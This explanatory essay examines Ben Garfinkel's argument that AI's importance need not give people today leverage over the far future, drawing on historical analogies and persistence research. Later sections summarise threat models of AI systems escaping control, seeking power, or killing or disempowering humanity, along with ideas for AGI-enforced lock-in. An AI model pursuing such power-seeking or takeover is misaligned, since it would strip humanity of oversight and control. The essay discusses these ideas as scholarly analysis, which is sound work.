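# Ben Garfinkel's objection that transformative AI need not give people today leverage over the long-run future

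## Garfinkel's argument that importance is not leverage

Ben Garfinkel researches AI governance, the study of how people's decisions might change the effects of artificial intelligence (AI). In 2018 he gave a talk, *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, in London at EA Global, a conference of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how their money and careers can do the most good. He accepted that AI may change the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, but argued that a technology can transform the world without giving anyone a way to steer the transformation. The Effective Altruism Forum published a transcript of the talk in 2019.

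Garfinkel already thought that AI deserved some of the movement's resources, and his talk was about how much. About 5% of the grants from the Open Philanthropy Project, the movement's leading grant-maker, then went to risks from AI, and most people in surveys of the movement did not rank AI first. But 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, was presenting AI safety and governance as especially promising lines of work, and quite a few people had changed careers or were thinking about it. Garfinkel wanted his audience to ask what share of the movement's resources AI should take in five or ten years, and whether the reasons that first drew people to the subject still held.

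### The "AI is a big deal" argument

The argument Garfinkel examined starts from longtermism, the view that effects on future generations, including very distant ones, should weigh heavily in deciding what to do now. It also relies on the prospect of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Garfinkel set out the argument as three premises and a conclusion.

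1. The future is what matters most. An effect that carries forward to later generations is probably more pressing, ethically, than one that touches only the world today.
2. Technological progress will probably make the world of the far future very different from ours.
3. Among the technologies that might cause such large changes, AI stands out.

Conclusion: working on AI is a very good way to have leverage over the future.

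Garfinkel largely accepted the premises. He found the reasons for caring about one's long-run impact compelling, and thought it very likely that the far future would look very different and that AI would be among the most transformative technologies. It seemed to him at least physically possible to build machines that can do everything people can do, perhaps much better.

Garfinkel disagreed with the inference. The three premises concern how much will matter or how much will change, not whether anyone can alter the direction of the change. The argument needs a fourth premise, something like the claim that when a technology changes the world a great deal, people who work on it early can foreseeably improve the long-run result. Garfinkel doubted this because he found it very hard to imagine how individuals early in the history of the wheel, steel, the steam engine or electricity could have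 done so.

His best-known illustration concerns an Englishman in 1780 who wants industrialisation to go well. Garfinkel said it is "really not clear" that this person could have done much to affect today's world in a lasting and foreseeable way.

Garfinkel pointed out only that the importance of the period does not establish that anyone in 1780 had leverage. He did not show that nobody did. Someone who recommends working on AI because of its importance therefore still has to show that people today have leverage over the long-run future.

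### Three tests of leverage

Garfinkel's description of what a longtermist should look for contains three separate tests. It should be "something that could go one way or the other", the outcome should be likely to last far into the future, and its lasting effect should be foreseeably good or bad.

The Englishman has leverage only if contingency, persistence and foreseeability all hold. Contingency means that the outcome could have gone differently had people acted differently. If rival manufacturers would have built the same mills a few years later, he changes very little by blocking or improving one mill. Persistence is how long the effect lasts. He might make one town a better place to work and see the improvement vanish within a generation. Even if he makes a permanent change, he still needs foreseeability, which means that someone in 1780 could have known which outcome would be better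 for people more than two centuries later.

Leverage in this sense is related to tractability, effective altruists' term for how much progress additional effort would make on a problem, but leverage concerns effects on the long-run future. A vaccination campaign may be highly tractable and still make no predictable difference a thousand years later.

Garfinkel gave no formula, but simple arithmetic helps here because the three tests multiply. Suppose that some development can end in one of two ways. Let V be the difference in value between the two outcomes, d the shift in probability that an actor can cause, s the chance that the result lasts, and q the chance that the actor has picked the better outcome. The expected gain from acting is then

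V × d × s × (2q − 1)

The last factor accounts for the risk of pushing the wrong way. The actor has probability q of being right and gaining V × d × s, and probability 1 − q of being wrong and losing the same amount. The expected gain is therefore V × d × s multiplied by q − (1 − q), or 2q − 1.

Now compare a vast technological upheaval, in which one person can do little, with a modest institutional reform. All the figures are invented.

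| | V | d | s | q | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upheaval | 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.55 | 0.001 |
| Reform | 10 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.04 |
| Upheaval with larger stakes | 40,000 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.55 | 0.04 |

Working on the reform is worth forty times as much as working on the upheaval, even though the upheaval has a hundred times more at stake, because the actor has more influence over the reform's outcome, expects the result to last, and has a good idea of which outcome to aim for.

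The bottom row shows the reply to it. If the stakes of the upheaval are multiplied by forty, the two options have the same expected gain, and with any larger multiple the upheaval has the higher one. Very large stakes can therefore outweigh low leverage, and longtermists usually have very large stakes in mind because they count all the generations to come. So the importance of AI is still relevant, and Garfinkel himself called long-term importance "perhaps a necessary condition" for leverage. The crux is whether d, s and 2q − 1 are merely small or so close to zero that no plausible V can make up for them. Foreseeability is the most treacherous of the three, because an actor who is only guessing has q = 0.5, which makes the expected gain zero however large the stakes are. If q is below 0.5, larger stakes increase the expected loss.

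### Instability, lock-in and accidents

Someone who works on AI can appeal to more than its importance, and Garfinkel went on to consider three more specific reasons for thinking that AI offers leverage.

Instability is the worry that AI will raise the risk of a permanently damaging war or collapse. Countries will compete for the economic and military benefits, the balance of power may shift, and new weapons may favour attackers or make accidental escalation easier. Garfinkel thought many of these concerns were plausible but so under-researched that nobody could yet say whether AI would be destabilising at all. His main doubt was whether the damage would last. A war that is mid-sized by historical standards would be a catastrophe for those who lived through it, but it might well have no effect on the distant future. He conceded that this was "a somewhat callous perspective".

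Lock-in is an event after which some important feature of the long-run future is much less uncertain than before. Choices about how AI is designed or governed might fix such features, much as the US Constitution and the outcome of the Second World War seem to have had very long-lasting effects. Garfinkel replied that examples of lasting lock-in are rare outside the major religions, and that examples where people could have predicted what would be good are rarer still. It is hard to know what to hold fixed while everything around it changes. He also thought it fairly unlikely that anyone would make an irreversible decision about AI soon, though he added that others might disagree.

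On accidents, Garfinkel instead questioned whether the published arguments gave good reason to expect an AI system to escape human control and wreck civilisation for good. If that happened, there would be little doubt that the effects would last, and it is easy to see in advance that this would be the worse outcome. In 2018 the published arguments were mostly in *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and in essays by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk. In the standard story, a single system becomes vastly more capable in a short time, its makers give it a simple goal such as producing paperclips, and it pursues that goal at everyone's expense.

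Garfinkel found it hard to connect this story with the way people build AI systems. In machine learning, developers supply a goal or feedback at the start, and the system becomes more capable under that guidance. Developers had also trained systems to do subtle things that nobody could specify precisely, such as recognising faces, so he did not see why human preferences should be uniquely hard to teach. He cautioned that he was not a technical researcher and did not mean any of these points to be decisive.

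### What he recommended

Garfinkel thinks AI is likely to matter a great deal, though he argues that this need not give people today leverage over the long-run future. In *The impact of artificial intelligence* (2023), he wrote that if AI ultimately replaces human labour in most domains, the closest parallels in world history would be the Neolithic Revolution, when farming began, and the industrial revolution. He does have reservations about forecasting transformative AI because the threshold is vague, but this doesn't cast doubt on the size of the change. In *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, an online Q&A from July 2020, he wrote that even with a video recording of the future he might have trouble picking out the decade in which AI had become as transformative as the industrial revolution.

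Garfinkel also did not argue that advanced AI is too distant to work on. After the London talk, a questioner raised the views of Andrew Ng, a prominent machine-learning researcher who likes to compare worry about superintelligent AI to worry about overpopulation on Mars. Garfinkel answered that he did not find arguments from distance compelling, since no one can be very confident about when such AI will arrive. However, he was not optimistic that anyone today could shape the handover of control to machines if it took a thousand years.

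Garfinkel's advice was favourable to AI work. He knew of no "slam-dunks" for improving the long-run future in any field, but he put AI safety and governance "head and shoulders above most areas you might choose to work in" because there were at least plausible routes to a lasting effect. He also thought that probably fewer than a hundred people in the world worked on technical safety or governance with very long-term effects in mind. That bears directly on d, since an extra person usually makes more difference where few others are working.

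In the questions afterwards, Garfinkel said that AI was "probably or possibly still the most promising area", but he granted that work on nuclear war and pandemics had a fairly clear lower bound on its usefulness, which AI work lacked. When asked which policies governments should adopt, he was reluctant to name any substantive one, and favoured building expertise and improving communication between government and industry. These steps are consistent with taking foreseeability seriously, because they improve the odds of choosing well later without committing anyone to a direction now.

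### His later statements

In the 2020 session, Garfinkel put the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe in the next century at 0.1% to 1%. An existential catastrophe is one that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. He knew this estimate was at the low end among people who worked on the subject, but he called it "more than high enough to justify a lot of work and concern".

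The estimate and the conclusion are consistent because the size of a risk is different from an actor's power over it. If the risk is 1% and a research programme can remove a tenth of it (an invented fraction), then d is 0.001. That may be plenty when the survival of civilisation is at stake and there is little doubt about which outcome is better. Garfinkel also thought that safety was probably more tractable than the other long-run risks from AI. Enough research, though perhaps a very large amount, would presumably solve the technical problems. Other risks might require international institutions far stronger than any that have existed, which no amount of research can guarantee.

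Three years later, Garfinkel returned to the question at length in *Ben Garfinkel on AI Governance*, a Hear This Idea podcast interview released in May 2023. One of the hosts imagined a "center for the governance of the Industrial Revolution" whose staff could see disruption coming but had no idea how to make it go better, and asked what would be different now. Garfinkel said it was "completely plausible" that people can do nothing about a number of the risks from AI. He repeated that people probably could not have done much about the largest lasting changes from the Industrial and Neolithic Revolutions, and he expressed the same doubt about several of AI's possible effects on politics and society.

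Garfinkel made an exception for safety. Almost everyone wants AI systems to do what their makers intend, so if researchers find reliable ways to control and check these systems early enough, developers will use those methods and the situation may stay stable. If the methods come too late, someone may release a dangerous system believing it is safe, and the damage may be irreversible. The outcome could depend on how many people work on safety and how much time they have. He called this a "pretty speculative story", but he could describe a mechanism for it, which he could not do for the spread of authoritarian government.

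War fell somewhere in between. He told Hear This Idea that whether a nuclear war happened during the Cold War seems to have been highly contingent, but that avoiding one for a few decades does not settle whether one will eventually happen unless the yearly risk keeps falling towards zero.

Garfinkel put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI this century at a low to middle single-digit percentage, higher than in 2020 but still below what most of his colleagues believed. He gave some other harms a chance of more than 10%, including the weakening of democracy as human labour loses its value. Yet he told the podcast Hear This Idea that people who care about the long run should probably put unsafe AI systems first, because they have the best chance of changing the outcome there. He was ranking problems by leverage, as he had urged his audience to do in 2018.

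Garfinkel's emphasis has changed over time. In London he warned of "justification drift", in which a community's interest in AI stays constant while its reasons change. He admitted to some of it himself, having begun with accidents and come to give more weight to instability. By 2023 he again put accidents first. A sceptic could call that more drift, although he explained the change using the test he had already set out in the original talk.

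In 2023, Garfinkel still held the argument for most of AI's long-run effects, but he had found one area where he thought it had less force. He has also spent his career on the problem. His GovAI staff page, *Ben Garfinkel*, lists him as executive director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation he was already running as acting director at the time of the interview. In its annual report, GovAI (2025), he wrote that its work had "never been more important".

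## What past technological revolutions show about steering them

In an 80,000 Hours interview released in 2020, Garfinkel considered what someone who saw industrialisation coming in 1750 could have done about it. They might have tried to influence which country industrialised first, help new machines spread abroad, or make growth start sooner. Garfinkel doubted that any of this would have made a lasting difference.

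If a well-placed official had moved the lead in industrialization from Britain to France, the nineteenth century would have looked very different, since Britain used its head start to build an enormous empire. But British dominance faded within about 200 years, which Garfinkel took as a sign that the effects of such a switch would fade too. That inference is questionable, because British rule left behind borders, legal systems and the wide use of English, all of which have outlasted the empire. The bigger problem for the official is that nobody in 1750 could have known whether people today would be better off with French institutions in place of British ones.

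People who helped spread cotton-spinning machines abroad were probably bringing forward something that would have happened anyway, since the British state tried to keep the machines at home and failed. Parliament banned skilled textile workers from emigrating, yet Samuel Slater left for America in 1789 with the design of the machines in his head and soon had a mill running in Rhode Island.

Faster growth has a similar weakness. If industrialisation had started ten years earlier, each later generation would have been about ten years further along. That is a large benefit while growth continues, but if growth eventually levels off, people in the distant future end up in the same position either way.

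### Farming and the pressure of competition

Garfinkel gave a more general reason for doubt in his July 2020 online Q&A, using the Neolithic Revolution as an extreme case. The world in which farming began was "anarchic" in the sense used in international relations. Its many separate communities had different interests and little ability to coerce one another or make credible promises.

If farming gave a community an advantage, perhaps because the same land could feed more people and therefore more fighters, no agreement to keep foraging would hold, even if every community preferred to forage. Sooner or later some group would take up farming, and its neighbours would have to follow or lose influence and risk subjugation. Garfinkel concluded that the spread of agricultural civilisation was close to inevitable, even though some evidence suggests that people often preferred hunting and gathering.

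An invented example shows how little one group could do to prevent the rise of farming. If each of 100 communities has a 5% chance of taking up farming in a given century, the chance that at least one does is 99.4%. A community that rules out farming for itself lowers that chance by about 0.03 percentage points. Archaeological evidence is consistent with this, since people began farming independently in several parts of the world, including the Middle East, China and Mexico. Competition also helped to spread industry. After American warships forced Japan to open its ports in the 1850s, Japan's leaders built arsenals, railways and factories to keep foreign powers from dominating the country.

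Competition between groups only selects for or against practices that affect how well a group competes, so it would have left early farmers free to choose many of their gods and marriage customs. But Garfinkel pointed out that norms and institutions tend to drift even when nothing pushes them in a particular direction, and that they drifted more before people could write them down. Early farmers were therefore poorly placed to influence the distant future. A group with a harmful practice would lose ground to its rivals, and a harmless practice would probably change beyond recognition over the next few thousand years.

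The effects of past disasters have not tended to last either. Garfinkel noted in the same session that societies had recovered from major collapses, such as the end of the Bronze Age kingdoms and the fall of the Roman Empire, within a couple of thousand years. This is some evidence against permanent collapse, but it has no bearing on a disaster that leaves no survivors.

### Electricity

Michael Faraday showed in 1831 that a moving magnet produces a current in a coil of wire. If he had wanted to make electricity go well for people two centuries later, he could have done very little. He could not have anticipated radio or the computer, so he had no way to choose which uses to encourage. He also could not have delayed the discovery for long, because Joseph Henry independently found the same effect in the United States at about the same time.

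People who made decisions later in the century had more lasting influence. In the 1890s a power company in Tokyo bought German generators that ran at 50 cycles per second, while one in Osaka bought American generators that ran at 60. Eastern and western Japan still use different frequencies. In the United States, New York and Wisconsin gave state commissions the power to regulate electricity companies in 1907, and state commissions still regulate them.

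It is less clear that these choices mattered morally. People live equally well on either frequency, and for most of a century Japan's split was mainly a nuisance. It did real harm in 2011, when an earthquake and tsunami knocked out power stations in the east and engineers could bring in only about one gigawatt from the west, but no buyer in the 1890s could have planned for that. Regulation matters more morally because it affects what poor households pay and how much coal utilities burn. It is also easier to revise, and several states opened their electricity markets to competition in the 1990s. Frequencies may have lasted partly because so little was at stake that nobody had a good reason to pay for changing them. If technical standards often last for that reason, a list of long-lived ones will overstate how much leverage people had in the past.

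The speed of change also matters. In a 2023 handbook chapter, Garfinkel discussed electricity and the digital computer as general purpose technologies, meaning ones that people can use across most of the economy. He argued that such technologies usually bring broad economic, military and political change, but very gradually and at different times in different places, because of various frictions and barriers. For example, Edison opened his first commercial power stations in 1882, and American manufacturers were still redesigning their factories around electric motors in the 1920s. IMF (2025), a magazine feature from the International Monetary Fund, similarly suggests that AI may rival steam, electricity and computing but will take time to have its full economic effect.

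A slow transition gives later generations many chances to undo an early decision, so that decision is less likely to last. It also gives people time to learn what the technology is for. The electrical engineers of the 1890s had a better idea of what they were choosing than Faraday did, and their decisions lasted. If AI follows the same course, the best time to influence it may be partway through the transition rather than at the start.

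### The campaign against the slave trade

An Englishman in the 1780s who wanted to improve the future could have campaigned against the slave trade instead of working on industry. In 1787 campaigners founded the Society for Effecting the Abolition of the African Slave Trade. Parliament banned the British trade in 1807 and voted in 1833 to end slavery in most of the empire. Slavery is now illegal everywhere, although it continues in secret. If the campaign was responsible for even part of this, its members did far more for people today than they could have by trying to influence how the steam engine developed.

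Whether abolitionists were responsible for ending British slavery depends on what would have happened without them. The historian Eric Williams argued in 1944 that economic change had doomed it. Christopher Leslie Brown's *Moral Capital* (2006) rejected economic determinism and traced the abolition campaign to British anxieties about empire and nation. Historians still disagree about how much ideas mattered, and Palmer's *How Ideology Works* (2009) offered an alternative account, starting from Brown's book.

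Brown's argument depends on the difference between believing that something is wrong and acting on that belief. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, an interview with *Asterisk* magazine, Brown explained that many people already found slavery wrong, but almost everyone with power in the British Empire benefited from it and kept quiet. The quarrel with the American colonists changed that, because each side found it useful to blame the other for slavery. Brown also pointed out that the abolition campaign began when the slave trade was at its height, which counts against the view that Britain gave up a dying business.

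The philosopher William MacAskill relies heavily on this research in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), his case for longtermism. He uses abolition to argue that moral values do not improve automatically as technology advances, and that they could have turned out worse than they did. According to HistPhil's *New Works in the Field* (2023), almost all current scholarship on abolitionism at least implies that mass opposition to slavery was not inevitable.

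Brown has made both stronger and weaker versions of the claim that abolition was not inevitable. He told 80,000 Hours that the changes of the nineteenth century were "actually very unlikely", but added that nobody can prove or disprove such a claim. In the *Asterisk* interview, he denied only that today's consensus against slavery was a natural result of modernisation, and said he was not calling it unlikely or highly contingent. He thinks slavery could have lasted well into the twentieth century.

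How much the campaign matters to a longtermist depends largely on whether slavery would eventually have ended without it. Another century of slavery would have been horrific for millions of people, but its effect on the very distant future might have been modest. If slavery would otherwise have lasted indefinitely, the campaign was among the most important things anyone has ever done. Brown's evidence does not settle which would have happened.

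It is also unclear how much any one campaigner mattered. Brown regards Thomas Clarkson as the most important person in the English movement. Yet he thinks Britain might still have had an antislavery movement, though a different one, if Clarkson had died as a child. The American Revolution seems to have mattered more, and the abolitionists had no control over it.

Abolition also tests Garfinkel's point about competition. Slavery was profitable, so a country that gave it up might have expected to lose ground to its rivals. But after Napoleon's defeat in 1815, Britain was powerful enough to put diplomatic and military pressure on other slave-trading states, and Brown doubts that Portugal, France or the Netherlands would have ended their trades without that pressure. He also claims that no country abolished slavery independently of British force or example. Haiti seems to contradict this, since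 enslaved people there rose up in 1791 and freed themselves. Still, his account of the slave trade suggests that a dominant power can sometimes spread a norm that competition would otherwise have weakened.

The abolitionists did well on foreseeability because they could see that slavery was wrong without predicting what an industrial economy would look like. They were less accurate about how slavery would end. Many expected it to decline steadily once the slave trade stopped, but it did not.

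Campaigners against slavery changed the law and moral norms, but they did not redirect the new industrial technology. Until the 1860s, British mills kept spinning cotton that enslaved people grew in the American South. This suggests that people living through a technological revolution may have more leverage over the moral and political questions of their time than over the technology.

### Institutions and norms that lasted

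Garfinkel grants that a few things have lasted a very long time, including the major religions, Confucianism and the US Constitution. The religions and Confucianism have persisted for two thousand years or more, though he adds that such traditions survive "at least in mutated forms". A great many other sects and schools disappeared. Confucius could not have counted on his ideas lasting, or known what later Chinese governments would do with them.

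The US Constitution is a harder case for a sceptic because its framers meant it to last. They even tried to stop later majorities from taking away a state's equal vote in the Senate without its consent, through Article V. That provision has held for more than two centuries, but its effect has changed. The most populous state had about 13 times as many people as the least populous in 1790, and has nearly 70 times as many today. The Constitution also stopped Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808, so the framers' power to bind later generations did not always serve good ends. Garfinkel knew of no formal political institution that had stayed largely intact for more than a few thousand years, though future institutions might be more durable.

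The norms that biologists set for genetic engineering in the 1970s came up in Garfinkel's 80,000 Hours interview as a possible success at steering a technology. In 1974 leading researchers called for a voluntary pause on some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The following year scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed on safety precautions, and in 1976 the US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines for the research it funded. This shows that people can influence how others use a technology very early, before any disaster has occurred. The long-run effect is much harder to judge. Officials relaxed many of the rules within a few years as the experiments came to look safer than scientists had feared, and nobody knows whether the precautions prevented an accident. They may have left biologists with a lasting habit of caution, but that would be difficult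 to show.

### Measuring persistence

Economists have tried to go beyond individual examples by testing whether historical differences between places still predict differences today. In a well-known 2001 paper, Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson compared 64 former colonies. They argued that where disease killed many European settlers, the colonisers set up institutions to extract wealth rather than protect property, and that these places still have worse institutions. The statistical link looked strong, with a t-statistic (the estimated effect divided by its standard error) of about 4, and researchers usually treat anything above 2 as significant.

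The economist Morgan Kelly thinks that many results of this kind are unreliable. Neighbouring countries resemble one another in many ways, so 64 countries provide much less evidence than 64 independent observations would. In *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2024), Conley and Kelly added three variables for broad geographical patterns to the settler mortality regression. The estimated effect then fell by more than half, and the t-statistic dropped to 1.5.

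They also simulated 250 imaginary towns, giving each a "historical" value and an unrelated "modern" value. Nearby towns had similar values. Without a correction for geography, 38% of the simulations produced a t-statistic above 2 and 8% produced one above 4. Conley and Kelly then retested 30 persistence studies from leading journals. Most had originally reported p-values of around 0.001 or lower, meaning that such strong results would be very rare if there were no real effect. Only two of the 30 remained significant at the usual 5% level. In the earlier paper *Understanding Persistence* (2020), Kelly had found that effect sizes in 25 studies typically fell by more than half after basic checks.

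History may still have lasting effects. Conley and Kelly stress that the true effects could be overwhelming or trivial, and that we cannot tell which from the available data. Jaime Sevilla reviewed several of the same papers, including work on Africa's slave trades and on the plough's influence on gender roles, in *Persistence a critical review* (2023). In a shorter version, *Persistence a critical review abridged*, he suggested that future studies might find an average effect of about 0.11 standard deviations for each standard deviation difference in the historical event. An effect of that size would explain only about 1% of the variation in the modern outcome in a simple regression.

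Even a flawless study of this type would be evidence that effects persisted, but not that people at the time could have foreseen them. For example, the settlers who died of yellow fever were not trying to influence property rights in the twenty-first century.

### Limits of the historical record

Only two past transitions are on the scale Garfinkel has in mind, which is too few to support much of a general rule. The people who lived through one of them, the start of farming, left no written record of what they wanted. Hindsight also tends to make whatever happened look inevitable, as abolition did to many readers of MacAskill's book.

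Hardly anyone in these periods was trying to affect the distant future, so the shortage of successes is weaker evidence than it first appears. Benjamin Franklin, one of the few who did try, left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia when he died in 1790, with instructions to lend the money to young tradesmen and let it grow for 200 years. By 1990 the two funds together held more than $6 million. But Franklin had designed the loans for men who had finished an apprenticeship and wanted to open a workshop, and industrialisation left fewer and fewer of them.

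Some of the most durable effects were unintended. Part of the carbon dioxide from the coal burned in early factories will remain in the atmosphere for thousands of years. An Englishman in 1780 who found a way to make industry less dependent on coal might therefore have had a very long-lasting influence, but he had no reason to try, because Svante Arrhenius did not publish his calculation of how carbon dioxide affects the Earth's temperature until 1896.

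## Theoretical reasons why AI might give more leverage

Garfinkel's comparison with industrialisation depends on how closely AI resembles earlier technologies. Some people replied to him that AI is different because it might kill everyone, developers could build it in many ways, and it might arrive suddenly. Other writers have disputed the broader claim that the effects of almost anything people do now will "wash out", meaning that they will fade until they no longer make a predictable difference. These writers argue that advanced AI could let someone make features of the world last for millions of years.

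### Extinction and AI takeover

A commenter on the transcript of Garfinkel's talk thought the big difference between AI and the agricultural and industrial revolutions was that an AI accident might kill everyone. The only other risks on that scale the commenter could think of were nuclear war and pandemics. The commenter also thought people could make such an accident less likely by doing safety research and discouraging arms races.

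This is a good answer to the analogy if the risk is real, because extinction is permanent and the Englishman in 1780 had no comparable disaster to prevent. Contingency is still in dispute, because developers might avoid the accident without extra help. In his 2020 Q&A, Garfinkel explained why he leaned towards thinking they would. An AI system's goals and abilities tend to develop together during training, so the makers of a house-cleaning robot would probably notice that it had bad goals before it could turn a door knob. For a catastrophe, promising training methods would have to produce murderous systems, and developers would have to miss every warning sign until it was too late. He doubted both, though he said the risk would presumably be higher if progress came in jumps. These are reasons to think the risk is low, but they don't show that safety researchers can't reduce the risk that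 remains.

MacAskill complicated the extinction reply in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI. He thinks that if humans died out but most other mammals survived, another species would more likely than not build a civilisation before the Earth became uninhabitable. If none did, he puts the chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of the cosmos at around 50%. If both chances were 50%, our region would have a 25% chance of staying empty. If the replacements would be as good as we are on average, preventing extinction is then worth about 75% less than it would be if nobody could replace us.

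That correction only divides the stakes by four, which is small by longtermist standards. MacAskill's point about AI takeover is a bigger problem, because AI systems that killed or disempowered humanity would probably build their own civilisation. Anyone who wants to prevent this for the sake of the distant future must therefore judge that the AI civilisation would be worse than a human one, not just that some civilisation is better than none. MacAskill sees no strong reason why we could make that judgement without also being able to judge whether American or Chinese dominance would be better, so someone who doubts that we can foresee long-run effects cannot simply make an exception for AI takeover.

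A sceptic could still be more confident in one judgement than the other. Suppose she is 80% sure that human control is better than AI control, but only 52% sure which country should dominate. The factor 2q − 1 is then 0.6 for preventing takeover, fifteen times the 0.04 for choosing a country. MacAskill replies that futures under human direction probably vary enormously in value too. That makes the choice between them matter more, but it doesn't help anyone choose correctly. The sceptic does have to defend her 80%, however, which would be difficult in the case of an AI civilisation full of happy minds.

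Garfinkel has some sympathy with MacAskill's priorities. In 2020 he wrote that, leaving tractability aside, improving a future where humanity survives is probably more important than avoiding extinction, because the gap between a mediocre future and the best possible one is probably vast. That is a large caveat, because his London talk was mostly about how hard it is to predictably improve the future.

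### The variety of possible designs

Another commenter on the talk contrasted AI with the wheel. A triangular wheel would not have worked, but many kinds of AI system might become very powerful, and the most effective kind might not win. Customers might stay with a less effective one because of branding or the cost of switching. The commenter concluded that people today could influence what future AI systems look like, "at least in principle".

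Competition may take that choice away again. If one design makes a company or an army much stronger, its rivals will have to copy it, much as foragers had to take up farming. Competition especially threatens designs that give up some performance for safety. In Garfinkel's 2020 Q&A, a questioner called Elliot argued that an AI system that will amass power to achieve its goals is more powerful than one that won't, so a group that builds such a system may have a huge advantage.

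Competition is less likely to eliminate features that don't put their holders at a disadvantage, and an AI system's ultimate goals may be such a feature. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman raise this possibility in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do every task a person can, at least as well and as cheaply. If developers learn to give AGI any goal they like, systems with very different goals might be equally good at making money or winning wars. For example, a kind ruler's AI generals would then fight as well as a cruel ruler's. Human societies have had less freedom to hold different values without becoming more or less competitive, because people's values affect how they work, fight and organise themselves.

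So the design reply is more convincing for goals than for costly safety features. But even for goals, it shows only that early choices might last. Companies replace AI systems far more often than countries replace their electricity grids, and an early choice about goals will have no lasting effect unless later developers keep it.

### Sudden progress and concentrated power

After the 2018 talk, a questioner suggested that AI is different because it is "a problem-solving machine". Garfinkel thought the best version of this idea was that people may hand over more and more responsibility to machines until they can no longer take it back. He found this fairly plausible over a very long period, but doubted that people today could shape a handover that took a thousand years.

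In 2020, Elliot suggested that if the first AGI became more powerful than the rest of the world, anyone who had influenced its properties would have had a huge effect on the future. Elliot asked whether the historical analogy therefore depended on AI progress being slow, and Garfinkel agreed that it did.

He gave two reasons why AI might break the pattern. First, sudden progress in one place could make one political community much more powerful than all the others. That community might be able to control what the others adopted, whereas no early farming community could stop its neighbours from farming. Second, values and institutions might be more stable once AI systems run most things, particularly if the dominant power has no rivals. Humans may eventually take almost no part in decisions, and Garfinkel wrote that a group with most of the say over the design and use of the AI systems at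 that point might have "a ton of influence over the long-run future".

Elliot thought a lead of a few months might be enough for one developer to get far ahead of the others. Garfinkel was unsure how abrupt progress would have to be for this to happen, but found it harder to imagine if progress was smooth. A lead of a given length matters more when growth is faster. If capabilities double every year, a six-month lead makes a developer about 1.4 times as capable as its closest rival, compared with 64 times if they double every month. In the Forethought essay, MacAskill expects an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly accelerates its own improvement, to turn even a small lead into a decisive one.

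A sudden AI transition might give a few people far more influence but make them worse at using it, because they would have less time to learn. Electricity spread slowly enough for people to learn what they were choosing, and Garfinkel thought the main benefit of smooth AI progress was that developers could learn from small mishaps.

### How AGI could preserve values

A third commenter on Garfinkel's talk did not see how AGI would lock in values any more than human brains already do. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI differs because brains die and nobody can yet copy them. Their paper, *AGI and Lock-in*, describes how an institution might use AGI to store a set of values, enforce them and defend itself for millions of years.

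Storing an institution's values is the easiest part of preserving them. Readers of a constitution or scripture have to guess what its writers would have thought about new problems, but an institution with AGI could store a whole mind that understood its values and consult it about each case. Engineers could protect the data by keeping several copies and using the version that most of them share. If each copy of a bit has an independent 1% chance of corruption, the majority is wrong about 0.03% of the time with three copies and about 0.001% of the time with five. An earthquake could destroy several copies at once, so the institution would keep them far apart.

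Enforcement is harder. AI systems could replace the officials, soldiers and police that every past regime has relied on, removing the danger that these people change their minds. But the systems would have to keep learning about the world, which might shift their goals. To prevent that, the institution could regularly reset them to an earlier state, have less experienced copies supervise more experienced ones, and put difficult cases to fresh copies of the original mind. MacAskill compares this last measure to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution. An institution that was very afraid of change could also halt philosophy and technological progress.

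The defence of the institution rests on the large assumption that it starts with uncontested military and economic dominance. From that position, it could run enough loyal AI systems to watch every possible rebel, and could power those systems with nuclear energy if a volcanic eruption blocked out the sun. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think powerful aliens are the most likely thing to disrupt such an arrangement.

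They are less certain about keeping AI systems loyal than about storing values or surviving attacks. They are especially confident that stability for millions of years on Earth is possible, because a civilisation could achieve it by giving up growth and new technology. But they mainly argue that such stability is feasible, not that it is likely. Perhaps almost nobody would want to build an institution they could not later change. Or most people might reach similar values after enough reflection, and then it might matter little who won.

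Feasibility matters because how long an effect lasts depends on its yearly risk of disruption. If something disrupts an effect with the same probability p each year, the chance that the effect lasts t years is (1 − p)^t. At 1% a year, about 9% of effects survive for 240 years, roughly the time between the Englishman in 1780 and today. At one in a million a year, about 99% survive for 10,000 years. Past effects may have faded because the yearly risk was high. If AGI can remove the causes of that risk, the fading of past effects is weak evidence about the future. MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, on which the ball moves wildly and then settles in one slot.

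However, removing a single cause may not achieve much. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman mention an analysis by Anders Sandberg indicating that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. A dictator who didn't age could still lose a war or fall to a coup. To bring the yearly risk down to one in a million, an institution would have to deal with all the major causes together.

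### Lock-in escape velocity

MacAskill wrote *Persistent Path-Dependence* mainly to answer the claim that effects wash out. His criteria resemble Garfinkel's three tests of leverage and require an effect to last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime. He estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover.

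MacAskill's mechanisms include immortal rulers, people who design their successors to share their values, and a world government. He and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that a world government's constitution could last for an extremely long time, because no other state would compete with it. MacAskill also describes a version with no dominant power, in which the groups that first settle star systems could keep them indefinitely if the systems are much easier to defend than to attack.

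Each of these could make an effect last, but in some cases it is harder to say which outcome would be better. MacAskill makes a reasonable case against global dictatorship. He argues that the people who seize such power are more likely than average to be cruel, and that a dictator can avoid hearing opposing moral views. It is much harder to say how best to divide up the stars.

A group seeking permanent control would not need the technology for it at the start. MacAskill imagines a world government whose leaders will very probably hold power for ten years. They use that time to secure another 20 years, then use those 20 to secure 40, and so on, a process he calls lock-in escape velocity. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman likewise expect that an institution could build up its stability gradually, which would spread the cost over time and let its leaders decide later exactly what to preserve.

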